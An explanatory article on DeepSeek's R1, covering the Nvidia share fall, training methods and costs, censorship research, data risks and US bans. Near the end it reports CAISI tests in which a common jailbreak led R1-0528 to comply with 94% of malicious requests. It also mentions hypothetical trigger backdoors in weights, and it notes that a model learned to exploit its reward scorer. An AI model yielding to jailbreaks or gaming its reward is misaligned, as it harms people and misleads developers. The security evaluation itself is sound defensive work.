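# The Guardian's Today in Focus episode on DeepSeek, January 2025

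## The episode and the share fall behind it

The Guardian's *How DeepSeek stunned the AI industry* (2025) is a 24-minute episode of Today in Focus, the newspaper's daily podcast. It came out on 31 January 2025. Four days earlier, excitement about DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese AI company, had led investors to cut the value of the US chipmaker Nvidia by a record sum. Helen Pidd, the host, interviewed Robert Booth, the Guardian's UK technology editor.

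According to the episode's published description, DeepSeek had launched a chatbot that appeared to perform as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT and other AI models while using fewer resources, and US technology shares had plunged. Pidd and Booth discussed how DeepSeek did this, the model's security and censorship, and why the launch had shaken the US industry. This account is based on that description, not the recording, so it does not attribute specific arguments to either of them.

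Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate born in Guangdong in 1985, founded DeepSeek in 2023 while running High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. The company began with registered capital of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, according to Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out*, an explainer written for Bloomberg in the middle of the sell-off. Most of its top researchers were fresh graduates of Chinese universities. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36kr that the obstacle to further progress was access to the best chips, which US export controls limited, and not money. (Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad.)

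R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It also has open weights: DeepSeek published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it.

The argument over Nvidia involves a few more terms. Training is building a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both take compute, the amount of chip processing a job needs. Most of that processing happens on chips called GPUs, and Nvidia makes most of them.

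### From R1's release to the episode

DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024. Its phone app, released on 10 January 2025, ran on an earlier model, V3, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). The "launch" the Guardian described was therefore a series of events over about two weeks.

- 20 January: DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's own reasoning model. The licence allowed anyone to build products on it. DeepSeek charged software developers $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model wrote. On the same day Liang attended a conference in Beijing that Chinese state television broadcast, as Michigan Public's *DeepSeek* noted.
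- 21 January: OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States, with the first $100 billion to follow immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) listed Nvidia among the technology partners.
- 25 January: downloads of the DeepSeek app reached 1.6 million.
- 26 January, a Sunday: the app took first place on Apple's US store, up from 31st a couple of days earlier, according to Economy Middle East. (Some reports date this to the Monday.) The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment".
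- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fell 17%. DeepSeek, swamped with new users, had a major outage.
- 31 January: the Guardian released the episode.

Andreessen was referring to 1957, when the Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit before the United States did. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, took the remark as a sign that China had caught up and might soon pull ahead. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published on the website of Andreessen's own investment firm, recalled that Sputnik did little except beep. Its importance lay in the expensive US crash programme that followed and the moon landing of 1969. If R1 was a Sputnik moment in that sense, American spending on AI hardware should have gone up, but investors that Monday were betting that it would go down.

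### The fall of 27 January

The total value of Nvidia's shares fell by $589 billion, or 17%, in one day, from about $3.5 trillion to about $2.9 trillion. The previous record loss for a US company was also Nvidia's, about $279 billion in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Nvidia makes up so much of the main share indexes that its fall pulled them down too, with the S&P 500 losing 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 nearly 3%.

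Rai and Purnell set out most of the investors' reasoning the same day. For two years investors had bet that better AI would need ever more of Nvidia's most advanced chips, so the share price depended heavily on future sales. Then DeepSeek appeared to match the leading models with less sophisticated chips and far less money (the figure in circulation was $5.6 million for training). It had published its weights and a technical report, so American companies could copy the savings. Meta and Microsoft had each committed to capital spending of $65 billion or more for 2025, largely on AI infrastructure. If they could get the same results from fewer chips, they would presumably order fewer, and the lower expected profits could bring down Nvidia's share price long before any customer cancelled an order.

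DeepSeek buys Nvidia's chips and doesn't compete with it, which weakens NBC DFW's simpler explanation that the sell-off came from worries about competition from a Chinese rival. The pattern of losses also fits the chip argument better. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which sell or run data-centre equipment built around Nvidia's chips, all lost at least 8.7%, and ASML, which makes the machines that chipmakers use, fell sharply. Meta's shares recovered during the day and closed higher, even though DeepSeek was a new competitor to its AI models. Investors seem to have decided that cheap AI was bad for companies that sell computing hardware and tolerable, or even good, for a company that buys it.

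The timing of the fall is harder to explain, because R1, its price and its weights had been public for a week. No technical news over the weekend of 25 January changed anyone's estimate of how many chips a good model needs. But DeepSeek was getting more attention. Its app climbed the charts, Andreessen posted about it, and Rai and Purnell describe shares tumbling as "hype" around DeepSeek "snowballed". Investors reacting to one another probably caused some of the fall.

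### Fewer chips, or more?

The weak point in the sellers' reasoning is the phrase "the same results", which assumes a fixed amount of AI work that companies would now do with less hardware. That Monday, *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (Nellis, 2025) reported the company's reply that serving users also takes large numbers of GPUs. DeepSeek's own difficulty in coping with its new customers was good evidence of this.

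"Jevons paradox strikes again!" Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote on the day of the fall, predicting that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became cheaper. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Analysts at Bank of America made the same argument as Nadella the day after the fall (Fortune, 2025).

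Whether this happens depends on how many more tasks people run. Total demand for compute is the compute each task needs multiplied by the number of tasks. If a new technique cuts the compute per task to a tenth and people run five times as many tasks, total demand halves. If they run ten times as many, it stays the same, and if they run twenty times as many, it doubles.

Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price of a task falls in line with the compute it needs, and the elasticity stays constant at e, a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 10 to the power e. Demand for chips rises only if e is greater than one.

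| Growth in use after a tenfold saving | Demand for compute, compared with before | Elasticity that would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | half | about 0.7 |
| 10 times | unchanged | 1.0 |
| 20 times | double | about 1.3 |

A value of 0.7 would mean a disaster for Nvidia and 1.3 would mean a boom, and nobody in January 2025 had a good estimate for AI. Other industries give no clear guidance. In Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025), Greg Rosalsky noted that most economists who study modern energy markets find a small rebound. People with efficient cars drive a bit more, but still burn less fuel overall. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave Rosalsky an example on each side. Jets made pilots far more productive, which lowered fares and increased flying so much that airlines needed more pilots. Tractors also made farmers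 far more productive, but people will only eat so much, and farming's share of American workers fell from 40% around 1900 to less than 2%.

Rosalsky also pointed out that Nadella had reason to want investors to believe the happy version. The same goes for Nvidia.

In February, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then its chief executive, added an argument that doesn't depend on Jevons. Investors thought that pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, needed heavy computing and that inference afterwards was a light task. Huang said this was wrong, Fortune (2025) reported, because teaching models to reason was the next way to improve them and still needed a huge amount of computing. A reasoning model writes out its steps, so each answer takes more processing than a short direct reply from a similar model. If a technique cuts the computing per word to a tenth but the model then writes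 ten times as many words per answer, each answer takes as much computing as before. By the time Huang spoke, the shares had regained most of what they lost.

### What happened to chip sales

Investors who sold Nvidia shares expecting it to sell less were wrong. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. The year-earlier quarter ended nine months after the share fall, so the doubling came on top of any earlier response by customers to R1. The company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

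Its customers' budgets also rose. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, including $135 billion to $145 billion by Meta and $170 billion by Microsoft. By the sellers' reasoning, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that stood to save money on hardware.

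None of this proves that selling in January 2025 was foolish. An investor who saw a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's value, and otherwise expected no change, would have valued the shares about 17% lower without forecasting a 17% drop in sales. That judgment could have been reasonable even though the bad outcome never came.

The doubling of Nvidia's revenue doesn't prove Nadella right either. He claimed that as AI gets cheaper, people use so much more of it that total demand grows, but revenue can double for other reasons. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate six days before the share fall, and Meta and Microsoft had also made their spending commitments by then, so a good part of the build-out was coming anyway. Nvidia has also released new systems since, and if customers pay more for each system, revenue rises even when they buy no more of them. Most importantly,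 the models improved, and a better product leads people to buy things they would not have bought before at any price. The effects of lower prices and better models both appear as higher sales, and they can't be separated in Nvidia's accounts.

Another problem with using capital spending as evidence is that it reflects what companies expect to need. In August 2026, IT之家's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, put the four companies' commitments for future years at nearly $2.4 trillion, though some of that was for things other than data centres. By then, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. In September, Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026) reported that capital spending would absorb almost all the cash the largest cloud companies generated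 from operations that year. Some of the demand certainly exists already. Amazon said it could not meet all of it even with a budget of $220 billion, and its cloud revenue grew 37% in the second quarter. But if the companies have overestimated how much AI people will pay for, Nvidia's revenue will be slow to reflect the mistake.

A better test of the Jevons argument is to measure the elasticity. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using records of how businesses bought access to language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Their preliminary estimates were "just above one", which puts AI close to the middle row of the table, and they concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons effect. With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, a tenfold saving would raise demand for compute by about 26%,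 a modest gain for Nvidia.

These short-run figures will miss products that take firms years to build. Still, they make it hard to attribute Nvidia's growth to falling prices alone. In a later version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 1.1, even a fall that large would only double the demand for compute, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a single year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), an abstract for a talk on the same research, reports that the average price customers paid, weighted by use, had stayed fairly flat. Many of them had apparently spent the savings on better models, which may help explain the rest of Nvidia's growth.

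## How DeepSeek built R1 and what it cost

DeepSeek first trained V3, a general language model that it released in December 2024, and then trained V3 further to reason, which produced R1. Almost all the computing went into the first step. The $5.6 million that alarmed investors was the price of V3's final training run, and the further training for R1 added a little to that.

### How V3 saves computing

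*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, splits large parts of the network into many small sub-networks, the experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, while some shared experts process every token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, so V3 does roughly an eighteenth of what it would do with all 671 billion active, though it still has to hold all of them in memory.

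If the router always selects the same few experts, the rest barely train, and the chips that hold those few become a bottleneck. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

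Mixture-of-experts models existed before R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020 and that Mixtral, a language model, had one by January 2024. DeepSeek's previous model, V2, also had one.

V2 also introduced the second saving, which reduces memory use. A language model uses information from earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid recomputing that information, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. In long texts, these lists take up a lot of GPU memory. V3 stores one much shorter list per token, plus a small record of position, and rebuilds the keys and values from that. This helps mainly at inference, so it probably did more to lower the price DeepSeek charged its customers than to lower the cost of training.

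The third saving came from using 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation in V3's training, where 16 bits are more usual. Chips handle shorter numbers faster and need less memory for them, but the larger rounding errors could have spoiled the training. DeepSeek reported that it was the first to show that the technique works on an extremely large model.

DeepSeek also had to work around the limits of its hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which calculate as fast as the H100 but exchange data with one another more slowly, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between machines, so DeepSeek scheduled the work to keep the chips calculating while data was in transit.

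### How R1 learned to reason

For the second step, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the method, begins with R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base version without first training it on worked examples.

The model gets a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task that comes with tests. It is prompted to write out its reasoning, which is not scored, and then its answer. It makes several separate attempts, and a simple program checks each one and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. R1-Zero also earned a reward for following the prompted format.

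The training method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model makes four attempts and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the words of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty helps keep it close to a reference copy.

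The formula reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. For example, one correct answer in sixteen has an advantage of about 3.87. If every attempt is right, or every attempt is wrong, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve hard problems some of the time.

DeepSeek's method takes less computing power than the older standard method, which trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers, because a model can learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. This happened later when DeepSeek used such a network to score helpfulness. The rewards kept rising while the model got worse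 at programming problems.

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives a final score of 77.9%, a difference of about two questions on a 30-question test. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

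The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment". The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that V3's training data already contained much written-out mathematical and programming reasoning, so the base model could produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

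R1-Zero was a poor product, though. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and built R1 in four stages, and Guo and colleagues give the AIME score after each:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, made largely from R1-Zero's own output and tidied up by V3 and human annotators (59.0%).
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language (74.0%).
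3. Retraining the V3 base model on about 800,000 samples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly correct answers from the stage-two model, and the rest covered things like writing and translation (78.1%).
4. A last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers (79.8%).

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics and did worse on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 75.8%. The four stages mostly improved usability. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model handles general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%.

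### R1 against o1

DeepSeek's claim that R1 was "on par" with OpenAI's o1 holds up for mathematics and competitive programming, and less well elsewhere.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
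| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek did not run its own tests of o1 because it had trouble getting access from mainland China. *DeepSeek-R1* instead uses the scores OpenAI had published, and the two companies may have run the tests differently. The 0.6-point lead on the AIME is less than one question, so it is not meaningful. The 17-point gap on factual questions is much too large to be explained by differences in testing.

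R1 might also have been trained on some of the questions. Students sat the 2024 AIME early that year, and V3's training data ran to July. DeepSeek deleted texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but it conceded that this would miss paraphrases. It is reassuring that R1 still scored 78.8% on China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, which took place after the training data ended.

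The best evidence from outside the company came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's rankings adjusted for writing style.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek published the V3 figure in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. It did not disclose the cost of R1's own training until the Nature paper in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

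| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making R1's training samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

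Together, these costs come to about $5.9 million. R1's share is small because V3 already existed. A headline that DeepSeek built R1 for $300,000 leaves out 95% of even this partial total.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had made the V3 number up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, checked it with a standard rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Over 2.66 million GPU-hours, that is roughly 340 trillion calculations a second for each chip, well below an H800's rated speed. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's figures were "if anything high" for a model of this kind.

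So the number is believable, but it covers only part of the cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself warned that the number left out earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries. The $294,000 figure for R1 similarly excludes two other ways of teaching a model to reason that DeepSeek tried and abandoned, one that scored each step and one that borrowed the search method of the Go program AlphaGo. It also excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model on a different type of chip.

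The costs of V3 and R1 are also hard to separate. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series as a teacher model in V3's final tuning, and the 5,000 GPU-hours in the table don't include the computing time needed to make that teacher. R1 in turn reused some of V3's tuning data.

Data Center Dynamics noted that DeepSeek didn't rent its servers. A rental rate of $2 per chip per hour is a reasonable way to price one job, but a company that owns its chips pays for them all year, and V3's main training took less than two months. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at that rate would cost about $36 million.

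SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to run them. OODA Loop, summarising the same analysis, gave a lower figure of about $1.3 billion for the servers, with more than $500 million spent on GPUs. Even the lower figure is over 200 times the cost of V3's final run. These outside estimates depend on guesses about how many chips DeepSeek had and where it got them. They also cover machines that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, and that were used for trading and serving users as well as training models, so the $1.6 billion is not the cost of R1.

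It was a mistake in January 2025 to compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million with Meta's planned capital spending of about $65 billion. Meta's figure covered a year of building and equipping data centres, while DeepSeek's covered one successful training run on chips it already had. If anything, Meta's budget should be compared with SemiAnalysis's figure, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the cost of one American model's final training run.

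Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was about four to seven times cheaper. Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote this, so it was somewhat older than V3, and training costs were falling throughout the industry. Amodei accepted that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, but "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested", according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*.

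Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", but his evidence for this was weaker. He compared DeepSeek's saving with a tenfold fall in price between GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was the price customers paid to use the models, which depends on profit margins and the cost of running them, so it is a poor measure of what either model cost to train. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls at the time.

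A fair comparison would take two models of similar ability and date, count the same stages of training for both, and price the chips in the same way. It would also include what each developer spent on failed experiments. The obvious counterpart to R1 is o1, but OpenAI had not published these figures. V3 was very probably cheaper to train than its American equivalents, perhaps several times cheaper, but the public figures don't support a more precise estimate.

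### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

The cost figure could also be misleading because of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have paid for part of R1's development.

In DeepSeek's own experiments, distillation improved a small model more than reinforcement learning did, and at far lower cost. The company used the 800,000 samples from R1's third stage to fine-tune smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on the AIME this way, while a Qwen base model of the same size reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model.

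In January 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation that month.

During the Nature review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They accepted that V3's training data included AI-generated text from the web. In the supplement to the Nature paper, they also acknowledged that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding any such material in the final phase of V3's main training.

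Outside researchers mostly found this rebuttal credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to repeat the work had shown that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's help.

That is a good argument against the idea that R1 *must* have been a copy, but it can't show what DeepSeek did, because the company has not published its training data. One of the denials covers reasoning examples and the other covers V3's main training. Neither covers the examples of ordinary conversation and writing that DeepSeek used to tune V3 afterwards, some of which it reused for R1. If those examples included OpenAI's answers, the answers would have affected R1's manner and general knowledge more than its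 mathematics, where R1-Zero had already done nearly as well without them.

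## Censorship and security in DeepSeek's models

The Guardian's description mentions the model's security and censorship together, but they involve three separate problems: what the model censors, what happens to the data people type into it, and how easily someone can misuse it. Because R1 has open weights, a company can run it on its own computers and avoid some of these problems, but not all.

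### The filter and the weights

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public, and the internet regulator audits how chatbots answer political questions, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

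DeepSeek's app has a filter, separate from the model, that deletes answers on forbidden subjects. In January 2025 users saw the app begin an answer about Chinese politics, then erase it and suggest another topic. Taiwan News, summarising a US congressional report, describes the filter as deleting answers before they appear, so the filter may do both. The paid service for software developers has a filter too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) used that service to ask R1 about 646 sensitive topics. The service rejected four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned blank answers for eight more.

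The rest of the censorship is in the weights, so it remains when someone runs R1 without DeepSeek's software. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied it in *R1dacted*. When they asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 left its reasoning blank and said it could not answer. When they asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it again left its reasoning blank and called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

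Researchers collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of them with official phrasing and refused only 2.7% outright. Official phrasing is arguably worse for the user, since a refusal at least makes it obvious that something is missing. Because the collection includes only questions that R1 censored, it doesn't measure how often R1 censors in general.

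DeepSeek's models became more restrictive over time. V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time and the original R1 only 30%, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). Both share a base model, so later training probably explains much of the drop. R1-0528, an update from May 2025, gave more stock answers that read like party statements.

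### How often DeepSeek's models censor

Estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions and count different things.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They counted refusals and answers that left out the essential facts, such as an answer about the journalist Gao Yu that did not mention her arrest.

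Qiu and colleagues took their 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and compared R1's written reasoning with its final answer. They counted cases where the reasoning used the topic's keywords and the answer used none of them. This measure is crude because an answer can discuss a topic in other words, but they counted no cases among 20 unrelated topics, such as global warming.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body and part of NIST, the national standards institute. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that included a test of their agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Each model answered politically sensitive questions, and its score was the average percentage of party talking points its answers agreed with. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*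 (Ticong, 2025) reported scores for V3.1, a later DeepSeek model. In December 2025 CAISI published results from a larger set of questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. These results are not comparable with September's.

| Test | DeepSeek | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals in Chinese (Pan and Xu) | about 36% | GPT-4o: 0% |
| Completely inaccurate answers (Pan and Xu) | about 22% | non-Chinese models: 6–10% |
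| On-topic reasoning, off-topic answer, in Chinese (Qiu and colleagues) | R1: 11% | unrelated topics: 0% |
| Party talking points in Chinese, September 2025 (CAISI) | V3.1: 12% | US models: 2–3% |
| Party talking points in English, September 2025 (CAISI) | V3.1: 5% | US models: 2–3% |
| Party talking points in Chinese, December 2025 (CAISI) | R1-0528: about 26% | Kimi K2 Thinking: about 26% |

CAISI's test could miss much of the censorship that Pan and Xu counted, because a model that refuses to answer presumably echoes no party narratives. CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones, but in English V3.1 echoed only about twice as many.

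CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which implies that the original R1 was less censored. But DeepSeek is not unusual among Chinese developers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, though its censorship score was only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

The sources disagree about how much switching language helps users avoid censorship. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, answered more than 100 prompts almost identically in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when tested in English and Mandarin on false claims promoted by Beijing. Language mattered more in an audit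 of DeepSeek's replies about the war in Ukraine, described by the think tank CEPA. The replies were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. That audit used only seven questions. Switching to English probably helps with some subjects, but it does not reliably avoid the censorship.

Some of this bias could come from training on already censored Chinese text. Pan and Xu doubt that this explains most of it. The models they tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, as one would expect if companies were restricting particular subjects. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the gap.

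The restrictions can also affect questions that hardly seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Where users' data goes

DeepSeek stores prompts and answers, account details and information about users' devices on servers in China, according to the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. This gives the Chinese government a legal basis for demanding users' conversations, and people outside China would be unlikely to find out if it did. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), by the House Select Committee on China, goes further and says the app "siphons data back" to China. That wording makes storage on a company's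 own servers sound like theft, though the government could still legally demand the data.

Two days before the Guardian's episode, the security firm Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Careless security like this could happen at a company in any country, and it exposes users to criminals as well as governments.

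On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had asked what data the company collected and where it stored it, and found the reply inadequate. DeepSeek had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

The United States acted more slowly at the national level. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, banned DeepSeek from government devices. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing it from the systems of all civilian federal agencies. The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' services that use DeepSeek's models.

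Udinmwen (2026) writes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the ban does not cover private computers or personal use, and that agencies will struggle to track the models inside other companies' products. China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext, according to Zhang (2026) in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, published by the state-run Global Times.

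Most of these data risks disappear when someone runs the weights locally. The prompts never reach DeepSeek, so the company cannot leak them or hand them to the Chinese state. If an American cloud company hosts the model, users have to trust that company instead. The federal ban makes no exception for this, so concern about storage in China can't fully justify the ban.

Another reason Homeland Security gave was that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Weights cannot send data anywhere unless other software allows it. A developer could in principle train a model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and that behaviour would remain in downloaded copies. But Eric Hartford, an AI developer, points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or surveillance in the weights.

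### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

CAISI's evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The security tests measured two weaknesses.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

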